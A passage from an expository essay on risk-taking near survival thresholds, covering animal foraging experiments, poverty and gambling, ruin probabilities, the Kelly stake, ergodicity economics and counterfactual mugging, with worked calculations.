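The bird's later chances to feed also matter. Houston and Rosenström (2023), in *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging*, point out that survival jumps at the threshold only at dusk. An hour earlier, a bird slightly short of its requirement may still find enough food, so the value of its reserves follows a smooth S-shaped curve. Lim and colleagues had argued that the Arrow–Pratt curvature measure is undefined in this model because fitness is a step function. Houston and Rosenström reply that the relevant curve is the one at the time of choice, which has a slope. N's utility jumps at the threshold because N has no time or means to recover after a loss. Any later chance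 to find food would smooth the jump, as fair bets did.

Some animals may face more than one threshold. Houston and Rosenström describe a forager for which surviving the night is worth 5, and surviving with enough energy left to reproduce is worth 7. Its average intake is enough to survive the night but not to reproduce, so a constant amount of food is worth 5. A moderate gamble with even odds of reaching the higher threshold, and no risk of falling below the lower one, is worth 6. A wilder gamble with even odds of reaching the higher threshold or starving is worth 3.5. This could explain why rufous hummingbirds in one experiment preferred an intermediate level of variability, which neither a concave nor a convex curve would predict.

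### Do animals follow it?

The early evidence looked strong. Caraco (1981), in *Energy Budgets, Risk and Foraging Preferences in Dark-Eyed Juncos (Junco hyemalis)*, kept four of these small songbirds in separate aviaries at 10 °C with ten hours of light a day. He had measured how many millet seeds a junco needs to keep its weight constant, and after the first 90 minutes of feeding a bird still needed 602 before dark. He withheld food for one to four hours, then fed the bird at a fixed average rate.

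In each experiment, one dish always contained the same number of seeds. The other contained one of two numbers, which were equally likely and averaged to the number in the first dish. The bird had 24 trials to learn what the dishes contained and then made 25 choices. Caraco counted 18 or more choices of one dish as a preference.

| Energy budget | Hours without food | Seeds per hour afterwards | Seeds by dark | Preferred constant dish | No clear preference | Preferred variable dish |
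|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1 | 120 | 900 | 26 | 6 | 2 |
| Balanced | 2 | 90 | 585 | 11 | 16 | 3 |
| Negative | 4 | 60 | 270 | 0 | 1 | 19 |

The birds switched in the direction the rule predicts, but the experiment has limits besides its sample of only four birds. Caraco lengthened the fast and lowered the feeding rate together, so hunger alone might have caused the switch. The preferences were also stronger than survival could justify. At 60 seeds an hour, a bird that always chose the dish with either 0 or 8 seeds would make about 67 choices before dark. On average it would end up 332 seeds short of the 602 it needed, and the standard deviation of its total would be only about 33 seeds. It would almost certainly fail whichever dish it chose. The juncos may have followed a rough tendency that works in the wild, but they can't have been maximising their chance of reaching 602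 seeds in the aviary.

Later experiments were less favourable. According to Houston and Rosenström, a 2013 review by the biologists Alex Kacelnik and Claire El Mouden found the predicted switch in only 10 of 35 studies that varied the animals' energy budget and the amount of food. Kacelnik and El Mouden argued that attitudes to variability are a side effect of how animals perceive quantities and have no survival value of their own. Their explanation relies on Weber's law, under which a given difference between two amounts is harder to notice when both are large.

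Lim and colleagues object that this theory predicts only caution about variable amounts, while some animals clearly prefer them. Houston and Rosenström list studies in which pigeons, rats, gorillas, macaques and other species chose a variable option over a constant one with the same mean. Lim and colleagues add that the studies contradicting the foraging rule tended to use larger animals, for which missing a day's food is rarely fatal. A meta-analysis from 2000 combined the two accounts, using energy budgets to explain which option animals prefer and Weber's law to explain how strongly they prefer it.

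The order of an animal's choices raises a more serious problem for the foraging rule. Rats that gamble and win tend to gamble again, and monkeys and people often switch away from an option after a poor result. Houston and Rosenström show that the rule never recommends abandoning the variable option after a loss, because a bird that needed luck before the loss needs it even more afterwards. The rule is mathematically sound, but it doesn't seem to describe how most animals choose.

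### The desperation threshold in people

Poor people have reasons both to avoid risk and to seek it, and studies have found them doing both. The "desperation threshold" model explains this with a utility curve that is steep around the point where people can just meet their basic needs. de Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle (2026), in *Explaining the paradoxical effects of poverty on risk taking*, attribute the steep section to needs that people can't partly meet, such as rent, since a landlord may evict a tenant who pays only 90%. Under this model, people just above the threshold should avoid risk, and people below it should gamble.

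In laboratory experiments, people mostly behave this way. Researchers typically set a minimum score that participants need to earn money, and participants choose the riskier option when the safe one won't get them there. Du Buisson de Courson (2026), in *The desperation threshold*, describes these results as almost unanimous. One pair of experiments also tested loss aversion by describing the same options as gains or as losses. Both the description and the participants' needs affected their choices, but need had a much larger effect. This suggests that people care where a bet leaves them as well as whether it counts as a loss.

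Laboratory thresholds are artificial, so evidence from people's livelihoods is more interesting. Du Buisson de Courson cites a study of farmers in twentieth-century Bangladesh and the nineteenth-century American South, who divided their land between a food crop and a cash crop. Selling the cash crop often paid for more food on average than the food crop provided, but the amount varied at least twice as much from year to year. Farmers with large farms and those with the very smallest both planted proportionately more of the cash crop than those with medium-sized farms. Those with the smallest farms may have had too little land to feed themselves safely. Du Buisson de Courson acknowledges that his search for studies was informal and probably favoured those that fit the model.

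de Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle (2025), in *Poverty is associated with both risk avoidance and risk taking*, tested it on 232 French and 240 British adults, whom they had invited to complete a survey every month for a year. The survey asked whether people would prefer a 50% chance of €800 or a certain sum, which rose from €100 to €700 in steps of €100. These choices were hypothetical. A risk-neutral person would take three or four of the seven gambles, and participants took 2.31 on average.

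The gamble might be attractive to someone who is €600 short of the rent. A certain €500 leaves her facing eviction, while the gamble gives her an even chance of keeping her home, though its average payoff is only €400. If she already has the rent but nothing to spare, a certain sum doesn't have this disadvantage. The model therefore predicts a V-shape, with the most caution a little above the point where gambling begins to help.

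De Courson and colleagues measured resources in two ways. The objective measure compared household income with unavoidable costs such as rent and energy. The subjective measure combined people's own estimates of their risk of becoming destitute, losing suitable housing and losing suitable work. In the table, "gamblers" are people who took more than four of the seven bets, which means they gave up a guaranteed sum larger than the gamble's average payoff. "Avoiders" are people who took none of the bets.

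| Monthly answers | Gamblers | Avoiders |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6% | 17.4% |
| Lowest 5% by objective resources | 8.4% | 34.7% |
| Lowest 5% by subjective resources | 12% | 23.7% |

Both extremes were more common among people with very little, although the increase in gamblers was statistically significant only for the subjective measure. The evidence for a V-shape was weaker. A V appeared when the researchers fitted two connected straight lines to the subjective measure, but only 3.9% of the answers fell below the turning point. A smooth curve didn't fit significantly better than a single straight line, and the objective measure showed no clear V either.

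The subjective measure may have worked better because people know things about their own needs and savings that the objective measure leaves out. De Courson and colleagues also consider a less favourable explanation, that some people were panicking for other reasons, which made them both gamble more and feel poorer. Past gambling could also have made some people poor. When a person's income fell relative to their costs, they took fewer risks on average. The survey suggests that desperate gambling exists, but that caution is a much more common response to poverty.

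### Karelis, Caplan and the value of getting closer

In *The Persistence of Poverty* (2007), the philosopher Charles Karelis argued that economists are wrong to assume that money always matters more to people the less they have. A person with several bee stings gets little relief from treating one of them, because the others still hurt, but treating the last one helps a lot. Karelis called goods that remove pain or misery "relievers" and thought they bring increasing returns until a person has enough. The economist Bryan Caplan, summarising the theory on Econlib, writes that with relievers, one should prefer a 50% chance of $1,000 to a certain $500.

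Karelis used this to explain why some poor people don't work, save or finish school, since a small improvement in a miserable situation may not be worth the effort. He also thought that giving poor people money unconditionally could make them work more, by bringing them close enough to having what they need that further effort would be worthwhile. In Econlib's *The Persistence of Poverty*, Caplan accepts that increasing returns are common and finds the examples of stings and blisters convincing. But he thinks the conclusion about work is absurd, because it implies that people on welfare would work even less if their payments stopped. He thinks they would surely take a job at McDonald's before letting themselves and their children starve.

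Karelis replied that his theory covers only incomes between subsistence and sufficiency. He writes in his book that utility might be discontinuous at the point of literal survival, but that he has no clear view on this. In his final reply on Econlib, Caplan argues that the concept of utility works perfectly well for life-or-death choices, as every robber who demands "your money or your life" assumes. He adds that people will work hard for housing and clothes even when they have five or ten times what they need to survive, so Karelis would have to exclude far more than starvation.

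Caplan is right that utility can represent such choices, as u does. But u also shows that increasing returns are compatible with hard work under threat of starvation. Suppose working costs a person 1 unit of utility in effort, and L is large. In Caplan's case, someone has 0.2 units of the resource and could earn 0.9. She should work, because that brings her to 1.1 and keeps her alive. If the government gives her 0.8, she already has 1 unit, and earning another 0.9 is no longer worth the effort. In the kind of case Karelis needs, someone has 0.2 units and could earn only 0.3. She gains nothing from working, since she would die with 0.5 anyway. If the government gives her 0.5, working brings her from 0.7 to 1 and saves her life. Which of them is right about a particular transfer depends on whether people's wages can get them over the threshold without it.

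Caplan also says in *The Persistence of Poverty* that there is little sign that poor people have increasing marginal utility for basic needs. The French and British data only partly support him. The poorest participants were more likely than others to prefer a gamble to a larger certain sum, as Karelis's theory would suggest, but most of them didn't.

### Estimating the value of being alive

N's refusal requires only that L be above 2, which nobody is likely to dispute. Larger prizes or smaller chances of death require a better estimate of L. Economists estimate it from what people pay for small improvements in safety, or from the extra wages employers must pay for dangerous work. If 100,000 people each pay $100 to reduce their risk of death by 1 in 100,000, together they pay $10 million and prevent one death on average. That $10 million is called the value of a statistical life.

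To find L from such payments, suppose a person has w dollars, enough that paying won't endanger her. She pays m to reduce her probability of death from p to p − r. At the highest price she would accept,

(1 − p + r) × (L + w − m) = (1 − p) × (L + w)

m = r × (L + w) ÷ (1 − p + r)

When p and r are tiny, m ÷ r is very close to L + w. If she has $100,000 and would pay $100 to remove a risk of 1 in 100,000, her L is about $9.9 million. This assumes she understands the risk. Estimates from wages have the further problem that dangerous jobs may attract people who worry less about dying.

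She can use the money only if she survives, so to accept a probability p of death she needs a payment of p × (L + w) ÷ (1 − p). It therefore doesn't follow that she would accept a 50% chance of death for $5 million, or certain death for $10 million.

| Chance of death | $10 million × the chance | Payment she needs under u |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 | $100 |
| 10% | $1 million | $1.1 million |
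| 50% | $5 million | $10 million |
| 90% | $9 million | $90 million |
| 99% | $9.9 million | $990 million |
| 100% | $10 million | no amount is enough |

These figures still assume that each additional dollar is worth as much to her as the last, up to hundreds of millions of dollars. If additional dollars are worth less, she needs a larger payment. If money can add only a limited amount to her utility, she may refuse a probability of death well below 100% no matter how much she is offered. Someone who cares about her heirs might accept a finite sum for certain death, but u does not include that motive.

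But she can't pay more for a rescue than she has. If she were certain to die otherwise, she would give nearly all of her $100,000 for a 10% chance of living. Dividing the price by the reduction in risk now gives only $1 million, although her L hasn't changed. She couldn't offer any more for a rescue that was certain to work.

Because of the same limit, N's spending on safety does not show how much N values being alive. If L is 1,000 units for both N and S, S would give up about 1 unit to remove a one-in-a-thousand chance of death. N would give up nothing, because losing any part of the last unit is fatal. An economist who looked only at this spending would wrongly conclude that N does not value being alive.

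## Repeated bets and the chance of losing everything

Whether someone who always takes the option with the higher average comes out ahead over many bets depends mostly on how much of their holding each bet puts at risk. A common defence of expected value is that they will come out ahead because luck evens out, but this is badly wrong for some sequences of bets.

### Double or nothing

In the interview *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (Conversations with Tyler, 2022), Sam Bankman-Fried, who then ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, said that a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about social welfare. The economist Tyler Cowen then asked him about a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth somewhere else and a 49% chance that everything disappears. After some caveats, Bankman-Fried was willing to consider the pure hypothetical. Cowen asked whether repeated play wouldn't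 lead to nonexistence, and Bankman-Fried replied that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence."

The same bet can be made with money. A player starts with 1 unit and stakes everything on each round, with a 51% chance of doubling it and a 49% chance of losing it all. Each round multiplies the expected holding by 2 × 0.51 = 1.02, so after ten rounds it is 1.02¹⁰, or about 1.22 units. The player then has a 0.12% chance (0.51¹⁰) of holding 1,024 units and otherwise has nothing. After a hundred rounds, the expected holding is 7.2 units, and the chance of having anything is about 6 in 10³⁰.

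Wins and losses can't average out over many rounds, because one loss wipes out every earlier win. A risk-neutral player also has no best plan, since playing one more round before stopping always raises the expected value, but a player who never stops is certain to lose everything.

Judge Kaplan, who sentenced Bankman-Fried for fraud in March 2024, described him as "willing to flip a coin as to the continued existence of life on earth". Cowen (2024) reposted the remark in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*. Kaplan also said that the customers' money was not Bankman-Fried's to use, an objection that would apply however good the odds were.

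### A fixed stake from a large bankroll

Suppose another player has 100 units and bets 1 unit at a time at the same odds. Let q be the chance that she ever falls one unit below where she is now. Either she loses the next bet, or she wins it and later falls by two units, so

q = 0.49 + 0.51 × q²

The solutions are 1 and 0.49/0.51, and since the odds favour her, the smaller one is correct. To lose all 100 units she has to fall by one unit 100 times, so her chance of ever being ruined is (0.49/0.51)¹⁰⁰, or about 1.8%.

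| Starting bankroll | Chance of ever losing it all |
|---|---|
| 1 | 96.1% |
| 10 | 67.0% |
| 50 | 13.5% |
| 100 | 1.8% |
| 200 | 0.03% |

If her bankroll lasts, luck evens out, but slowly. After n bets, her expected gain is 0.02 × n and the standard deviation is about √n, so her expected gain is smaller than the standard deviation until she has made 2,500 bets.

The bet that gains 3 units or loses 1 on a fair coin is much better. Here q = ½ + ½ × q⁴, which gives about 0.544. If S starts with 10 units and keeps taking the bet forever, S's chance of ever dying is 0.544¹⁰, or about 0.2%. N's chance is 54.4%. Nearly all of N's danger comes from the first toss, which has a 50% chance of killing N before the good odds on later tosses can help.

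Gerber studied the same problem for insurance companies in *The Surplus Process as a Fair Game*. If a company's surplus starts at x and grows at a constant average rate with constant variance, its chance of ruin is e^(−Rx), where R is twice the average gain divided by the variance. For the player with 100 units, R is about 0.04, and the formula again gives 1.8%.

Gerber also considered a company that sets its premiums so that its expected utility stays the same from one period to the next. Under mild conditions, such a company is certain to be ruined eventually unless its utility has an upper bound. Linear utility has no upper bound, so a risk-neutral insurer that charges exactly the expected cost of its claims will eventually be ruined. Gerber adds that the average time until ruin may be infinite, which makes the result less alarming.

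Snow (1985), in the thesis *Risk and Uncertainty*, also derived a utility function from the chance of ruin. Someone with 100 units might accept at most a 1% chance of ever losing them all. Setting e^(−100R) to 0.01 gives an R of 0.046, and she can stay within her limit by taking only bets that don't lower the average of −e^(−0.046w), where w is her wealth. With a 51% chance of winning, this allows even-money bets of up to 0.87 units. A limit on her chance of going broke is enough to give her a curved utility function, whatever she feels about money.

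### Samuelson's colleague and Ross's reply

The economist Paul Samuelson once offered some colleagues a coin toss that would win them $200 or lose them $100. One declined, saying he would feel the loss more than the gain, but offered to take 100 such tosses. Together, the 100 tosses have an expected gain of $5,000 and only about a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing money. In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), Samuelson argued that his colleague had committed a fallacy of large numbers.

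His proof works backwards. Suppose the colleague would refuse a single toss at every level of wealth he could reach during the sequence. After 99 tosses, he would want to refuse the hundredth whatever had happened so far, so he prefers 99 tosses to 100. For the same reason, he prefers 98 to 99, and so on down to none.

The colleague was impressed by how likely he was to come out ahead, and Samuelson showed why that can't be the whole basis for a choice. Take the rule "choose whichever option will more probably leave you better off", and compare three options:

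- X has a 51% chance of winning $1 and a 49% chance of losing $100.
- Y changes nothing.
- Z has a 51% chance of losing $1 and a 49% chance of winning $100.

The rule ranks X above Y and Y above Z. But if X and Z are independent, Z pays more than X unless X wins its dollar and Z loses one, which happens only 26% of the time. So the rule also ranks Z above X, which makes its rankings circular.

Samuelson's theorem depends heavily on the colleague refusing a single toss at every level of wealth. In a footnote, Samuelson warned that if single tosses become acceptable at higher incomes, and losses at lower incomes aren't infinitely bad, a long sequence might well be the best choice. Ross showed in *Adding Risks* (1999) that accepting a sequence of good bets is consistent with expected utility theory and quite common.

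For example, suppose each dollar above the colleague's present wealth adds 1 to his utility, and each dollar below it subtracts 2.5. One toss changes his expected utility by ½ × 200 − ½ × 250 = −25, so he refuses it. Two tosses leave him $400 up, $100 up or $200 down, with probabilities of ¼, ½ and ¼. They change his expected utility by ¼ × 400 + ½ × 100 − ¼ × 500 = +25, so he accepts them. His utility curve has a corner at his present wealth, and the first toss moves him away from it whichever way the coin lands.

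N's case is similar, since N refuses the running bet at 1 unit but would accept it at 2. Suppose L is 1,000 and someone offers N a package of tosses that ends early only if N dies. N has about a 46% chance of surviving the package, and each additional toss raises N's average holding by a little under half a unit. With roughly 1,200 tosses or more, the gains outweigh the risk of death and N should accept. Few people would want to give N this advice, which depends on u being linear above the threshold. Samuelson notes that no number of tosses would tempt someone at the minimum of subsistence for whom any loss is almost infinitely bad.

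He thought his colleague should have asked for 100 tosses that each won $2 or lost $1, which would divide the original risk instead of adding 99 more to it. Insuring more ships makes an insurance company's owners safer only if there are also more owners to share the losses. Arrow and Lind later made a similar argument about taxpayers.

### The Kelly stake

A player who can choose her own stakes might bet a fixed share, f, of whatever she has at the time. If she wins W of n even-money bets, her wealth has been multiplied by

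(1 + f)^W × (1 − f)^(n − W)

Over a long sequence, the share of bets she wins settles near her chance of winning each one, p. The logarithm of her wealth then grows by an average per round of

g = p × ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − f)

This is greatest where p ÷ (1 + f) = (1 − p) ÷ (1 − f), which gives f = 2p − 1. With a 51% chance of winning, she should stake 2% of her wealth each time. This is called the Kelly stake, after John Kelly, who published the rule in 1956. The table shows final wealth after 1,000 rounds as a multiple of starting wealth. A player with median luck wins 510 of the 1,000 rounds.

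| Share staked | Average final wealth | Median final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.22 | 1.16 |
| 2% (Kelly) | 1.49 | 1.22 |
| 4% | 2.22 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 7.37 | 0.05 |
| 100% | 398 million | 0 |

Staking more always raises the average, but that average then comes from fewer lucky sequences. A player who stakes more than about 4% will typically lose money even though the bets favour her.

A Kelly bettor never reaches zero if she can divide her money without limit, but she can still fall below a survival threshold. Applying Gerber's formula to the logarithm of her wealth shows that her chance of ever falling to a given fraction of her starting wealth is about equal to that fraction. She therefore has about a 50% chance of falling to half her starting wealth at some point. If S started with 10 units and bet this way, S would have about a 10% chance of ever falling to 1 unit.

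S can avoid this by setting aside the unit needed for survival and staking 2% of the rest. For the running bet, the Kelly stake is a third of the bettor's holding. If N staked a third of a unit, N wouldn't survive tails, and if N set a unit aside, N would have nothing to bet with.

### Is long-run growth a reason, or logarithmic utility restated?

The function g is also the expected logarithmic utility of a single round, so a Kelly bettor makes the same bets as someone who maximizes expected utility on Bernoulli's curve. People have long disputed whether growth explains that choice or only redescribes it.

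The physicist Ole Peters takes the first view, which he calls ergodicity economics. A process is ergodic if its average across many parallel runs equals its average over time within one run. For example, a coin toss might raise a player's wealth by 50% or cut it by 40%. Across many players, average wealth grows by 5% per toss. But one win and one loss together multiply a player's wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a drop of about 5% per toss. As Collins explains in *Risk and loss aversion in ergodicity economics*, most players lose money on a bet like this, and in the long run everyone does.

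In *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, Peters and Adamou (2018) argue that since a person lives through only one sequence of events, she should care about how fast her wealth grows over time. The matching utility function is then logarithmic if her bets multiply her wealth and linear if they add or subtract fixed amounts. In *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, Peters and Gell-Mann (2014) also call the usual account circular, because economists encode a person's choices in a utility function and then derive the same choices from it.

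In *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) replied to an article Peters had published the year before. They write that expected utility theory applies to a single choice made once by one person, and doesn't require averaging over time or parallel worlds. They also point out that experiments contradicted the theory long ago. This is a good answer to the charge of circularity, since no experiment could contradict a theory that merely returned its inputs.

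Their counterexample to the growth rule starts with $10,000 and lasts three rounds. Process A divides wealth by 1,000 each round, leaving a thousandth of a cent at the end. Process B multiplies wealth each round by 10 with a probability of 99.99%, and by 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ otherwise. B has a better than 99.9% chance of ending with $10 million, and nearly everyone would choose it. But the average power of ten per round is −3 for A and about −19 for B, so A has the higher growth rate.

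Peters could answer that three rounds aren't the long run, and that B's disaster will almost surely happen within 100,000 rounds. But this answer implies that the growth rate matters only to someone who will play for long enough, and most people's largest decisions come up a few times at most.

Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, compares the two theories on a standard investment problem. An investor divides her money between a safe asset with return r and a risky one with expected return μ and volatility σ. The growth rule has her put a share (μ − r) ÷ σ² into the risky asset. With a common family of utility functions, the expected-utility answer is

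(μ − r) ÷ (γ × σ²)

where γ is her wealth times her curvature coefficient. Logarithmic utility has a γ of 1, and only then do the two answers agree. If the returns are 3% and 7% and the volatility is 20%, the growth rule puts everything into the risky asset, while someone with a γ of 4 should invest a quarter.

Neither formula includes the length of the investment, so an investor with a γ of 4 should keep a quarter of her money in the risky asset whether she invests for one year or forty. More time never brings her closer to the growth rule. Toda's title overstates his case, and some of his evidence concerns where Peters publishes and how he writes about opponents, but the investment result doesn't depend on the title or that evidence.

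The growth criterion is more useful as a description of behaviour. According to *Expected Growth Criterion* (2022), the neurobiologist Oliver Hulme and his colleagues found that people's choices fitted roughly logarithmic utility when gambles multiplied their money, and linear utility when gambles added to it. Doctor and colleagues object that the analysis treated each round's result as money received, when it was only one step towards a final payment. Subjects made 312 choices in each condition, and only ten randomly picked rounds determined their pay. Doctor and colleagues also suggest that the multiplied payoffs were harder to work out, which could have made people more cautious.

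The case where maximising long-run growth implies linear utility is the more worrying one here. Peters and Adamou say that additive changes are a good model for someone with a wage and no savings. On their account, then, a person who lives from payday to payday should be risk-neutral, although she is the most likely to resemble N. Long-run growth is a poor guide for someone whose bets may end this week. Some critics of Peters and Adamou also assume that the bettor can keep betting. A blog post on the dispute, *In this particular battle between physicists and economists, I'm taking the economists' side* (2020), recommends accepting a favourable $100 bet, but assumes that this isn't "the last $100 in your life".

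The growth argument gives someone a good reason to have logarithmic utility if she expects to make many bets sized in proportion to her wealth and mainly wants to do well when her luck is typical. It doesn't show that everyone else should.

### Wealth now and wealth at the end

People can also value final wealth linearly and still have good reason not to be risk-neutral today. Suppose someone holds 1 unit and can turn it into 10 by next week, but can invest no more than 1 unit this way. Someone else offers her a 50% chance of 3 units today in exchange for the unit she has.

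If she refuses, she will have 10 units next week. If she accepts and wins, she invests 1 unit, keeps the other 2, and ends up with 12. If she loses, she has nothing to invest and ends up with 0. Accepting therefore gives her an expected ½ × 12 = 6 units next week, so she should refuse, even though the bet would raise her expected holding today from 1 to 1.5. Her utility is linear in next week's wealth but concave in today's.

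An opportunity with a minimum size has the opposite effect. If she could turn 3 units into 30 but couldn't invest less than 3, she should give up her 1 unit for even a 4% chance of 3 today, because 4% of 30 is 1.2, which is more than the 1 unit she has. If she could multiply any amount by 10, a unit today would always be worth 10 next week, and she could go back to ranking today's bets by expected value.

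Bankman-Fried raised a version of this problem in his interview with Cowen. He wanted to assume that the two Earths couldn't interact, because otherwise people from the first might have colonised the second anyway. Suppose one Earth would eventually settle a thousand planets, and two Earths would settle the same thousand a little sooner. If value is linear in the number of planets settled, even someone who is risk-neutral about the final total should refuse to play, because winning would add almost no value and losing would mean that none of the thousand planets were settled.

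By the same reasoning, N could have a large L without placing any special value on life. Suppose N cares only about final wealth and will earn another 1,000 units over a lifetime if N survives this week. Losing the last unit is then a total loss of 1,001 units for N, the same as if L were 1,000 and N had no future earnings.

### Populations that share a risk

A bet can also be repeated across the members of a population. In a species with two types, each member of the safe type might leave 1.2 descendants, while each member of the gambling type leaves 3 or none with equal chance, an average of 1.5. In 1996 the economist Arthur Robson analysed how natural selection acts on such gambles. Which type it favours depends on whether the members' luck is independent.

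| Type, starting with 1,000 members | Average number after 10 generations | Chance that any are left |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 6,192 | 100% |
| Gambling, each with its own draw | 57,665 | almost 100% |
| Gambling, one draw for everyone | 57,665 | 0.1% |

Under independent risk, about half the gamblers succeed in each generation, so their population grows by close to 50% each time and soon outnumbers the safe type. This requires several founders, because any single gambler's line may die out. If s is the chance that it eventually does, then s = ½ + ½ × s³, which gives 61.8%. With ten founders, the chance that every line dies out is 0.8%.

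Under shared risk, a good season triples the gambling type's whole population and a bad one kills it, leaving the safe type to take over. The average after ten generations is the same as before, but it now comes entirely from a 1 in 1,024 chance of about 59 million descendants. The gambling type is in the same position as the double-or-nothing player, however many members it has.

A population facing shared risk can do better if some members gamble and the rest play safe than if all do the same. By the same calculation that gave the Kelly stake, the best share of gamblers is one sixth. The population then multiplies by 5/6 × 1.2 + 1/6 × 3 = 1.5 in a good season and by 5/6 × 1.2 = 1 in a bad one. One season of each multiplies it by 1.5, compared with 1.44 for a population that always plays safe. But the members who gamble in a bad season leave no descendants.

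## Bets between a party that needs the resource and one that does not

Suppose a fair coin toss will leave you with $100,000 if it lands heads and $1,000 if it lands tails. Before the toss, you can arrange to get an extra dollar in one of the two outcomes. If your utility is logarithmic in money, the dollar adds about a hundred times as much utility after tails, so you should choose to get it then. If your utility is linear in money, the dollar adds the same utility in both outcomes, so you have no reason to prefer getting it in one over the other.

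Many economists think it makes no sense to say that a dollar is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one, since nobody can measure one person's satisfaction against another's. This is a problem when the rich and the poor are different people. It doesn't arise with the coin flip, because either outcome could happen to you, and your choices between gambles show how you weigh them.

### A different slope in each outcome

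Utility can be linear within each outcome and still be steeper in one than in the other. Suppose you are equally likely to turn out rich or poor, and each unit is worth 1 to you if you are rich and 4 if you are poor, however many units you get. A bet in which you gain 3 units if you are rich and lose 1 if you are poor has an expected value of +1 unit, but it changes your expected utility by ½ × 3 − ½ × 4 = −½, so you should refuse. If someone instead waits until you know which you are and then offers you a new coin toss for the same amounts, you should accept whether you are rich or poor. You are risk-neutral about bets within an outcome, but not about bets that move units between outcomes.

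This pattern is common when stakes are small, because a smooth utility curve is nearly straight around any one level of wealth but has different slopes at different levels.

A familiar objection to linear utility is that nobody who had it would have a reason to buy insurance. Lahiri (2024) shows in *State-Dependent Linear Utility Functions for Monetary Returns* that people with linear utility would buy it if money were worth more to them when they suffer the loss. Suppose a woman has a 10% chance of losing 100 units, and a unit is worth 1 to her if she avoids the loss and 2 if she doesn't. Without insurance, her expected loss of utility is 0.1 × 2 × 100 = 20. A fair premium of 10 units lowers her expected utility by only 10 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2) = 11, so she should buy the insurance, and she should be willing to pay up to about 18 units for it.

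Lahiri explains the steeper slope by saying that bad news makes people more careful with money, even if they haven't lost anything, much as reports of bicycle thefts make everyone in a neighbourhood worry about their bicycles. But those reports might only change how likely people think a theft is. A better explanation is that the loss would leave the insurance buyer poorer, though this no longer applies once insurance replaces what she lost. If the slopes really were fixed, she would keep buying cover at fair prices long after she had insured the whole 100 units, so fixed slopes are a good approximation only for limited amounts.

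The function u has a slope of 1 everywhere above the threshold, so an extra unit is worth the same whether you have 1 unit or 10. But if tails leaves you with nothing, arranging to get a unit after tails is worth ½ × (L + 1), while getting one after heads is worth ½.

### Counterfactual mugging when the money keeps you alive

In some problems, you have to choose after the coin has landed. In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Nesov (2009) imagines Omega, a perfectly honest being that can predict what you would do in any situation. Omega tells you that it tossed a fair coin, which came up tails, and asks you for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay after tails. You didn't know about any of this before the toss, and you will never meet Omega again.

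A policy is a rule for acting that you choose before learning which outcome occurred. We can judge policies ex ante, or by your prospects before the toss. With linear utility, the policy of paying gains you an average of ½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = $4,950, and refusing gains you nothing.

The case for paying doesn't depend much on linear utility, because the prize is large enough compared with the payment to outweigh ordinary caution about money. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* gives the condition for paying as ½ × U(−$100) + ½ × U(+$10,000) > 0. If you have logarithmic utility and wealth w, paying is the better policy when (w − 100) × (w + 10,000) > w², which is true if you have more than about $101.

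Needing the money to survive makes a large difference. Suppose you hold exactly $100 whichever way the coin lands, and you will die if you have less. Measure L in dollars and move the threshold in u to $100. Refusing is then worth L + 100, and paying is worth

½ × (L + 10,100) + ½ × 0 = ½L + 5,050

Paying is the better policy only if you value your life, L, at less than $9,900, and few people do. The table shows how paying changes your utility compared with refusing when L is $1,000,000.

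| | Judged before the toss | Judged after tails |
|---|---|---|
| You can spare the $100 | +4,950 | −100 |
| You die without the $100 | −495,050 | −1,000,100 |

The usual dispute about counterfactual mugging concerns someone who can spare the money. According to an article on the LessWrong forum, people generally agree that you should commit to paying if you get the chance before the toss, and disagree only about what to do if you made no commitment. Under updateless decision theory, you follow the policy that was best before you learned anything, so you pay. One commenter on Nesov's post argued that if you want to be the kind of person who pays, you have to pay when the time comes. Another replied that the coin has already landed, so handing over $100 can't improve your chance of getting $10,000.

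If you need the $100 to live, supporters and critics of updateless reasoning should agree that you should keep it. Paying was a bad policy even before the coin toss, so an updateless agent wouldn't have committed to it. Refusing to pay in this case therefore doesn't show that you reject updateless reasoning.

A symmetric version, the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, separates the two issues. Omega asks you for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives you $10,000 if you would also have paid had it landed the other way. Someone who always pays gains $9,900 for certain, and someone who never pays gains nothing. If you have only $100 and Omega hands over the prize before you can starve, paying leaves you alive with $10,000 either way, so it is better however large L is. But in Nesov's original problem, the policy of paying leaves you worse off after tails in order to make you better off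 after heads.

Small dollar stakes may have shaped people's intuitions about the original problem. Most people who read about it can afford to lose $100, so their willingness to pay is weak evidence about policies that could kill someone. In the comments on Nesov's post, someone raised the stakes by having Omega ask you to murder 15 people. One commenter would do it, "of course", as long as Omega was trustworthy. Another thought that anyone who seemed to face this choice had more likely gone insane. This version also shifts the harm from you to the 15 victims.

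### Moving units from one person to another

Now suppose N and S are two separate people, and someone can move units between them, with some units gained or lost in the transfer. N holds 1 unit in one case and none in the other.

| Transfer | Before (N, S) | After (N, S) | Change in total units | Change in total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take N's only unit and give S 3 | 1, 10 | 0, 13 | +2 | 2 − L |
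| Take 3 units from S and give N 1 | 0, 10 | 1, 7 | −2 | L − 2 |

Taking N's unit raises total utility only if L is below 2, and taking 3 units from S raises it only if L is above 2. The cut-off is the same because both transfers exchange one unit that decides whether N lives for three that S can do without. If L is above 2, someone maximising the total number of units would make the wrong choice in both cases.

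At L = 1,000, it would be worth taking up to 9 units from S to give N 1 unit. Taking all 10 would save N but kill S, and total utility would fall by 9.

N considered only N's own prospects when turning down the running bet, whereas these transfers help one person at another's expense. Adding up utilities assumes that it doesn't matter who originally owned the units and that a point of utility for N matters as much as a point for S, and both assumptions need a defence.

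### Harsanyi's argument for adding utilities

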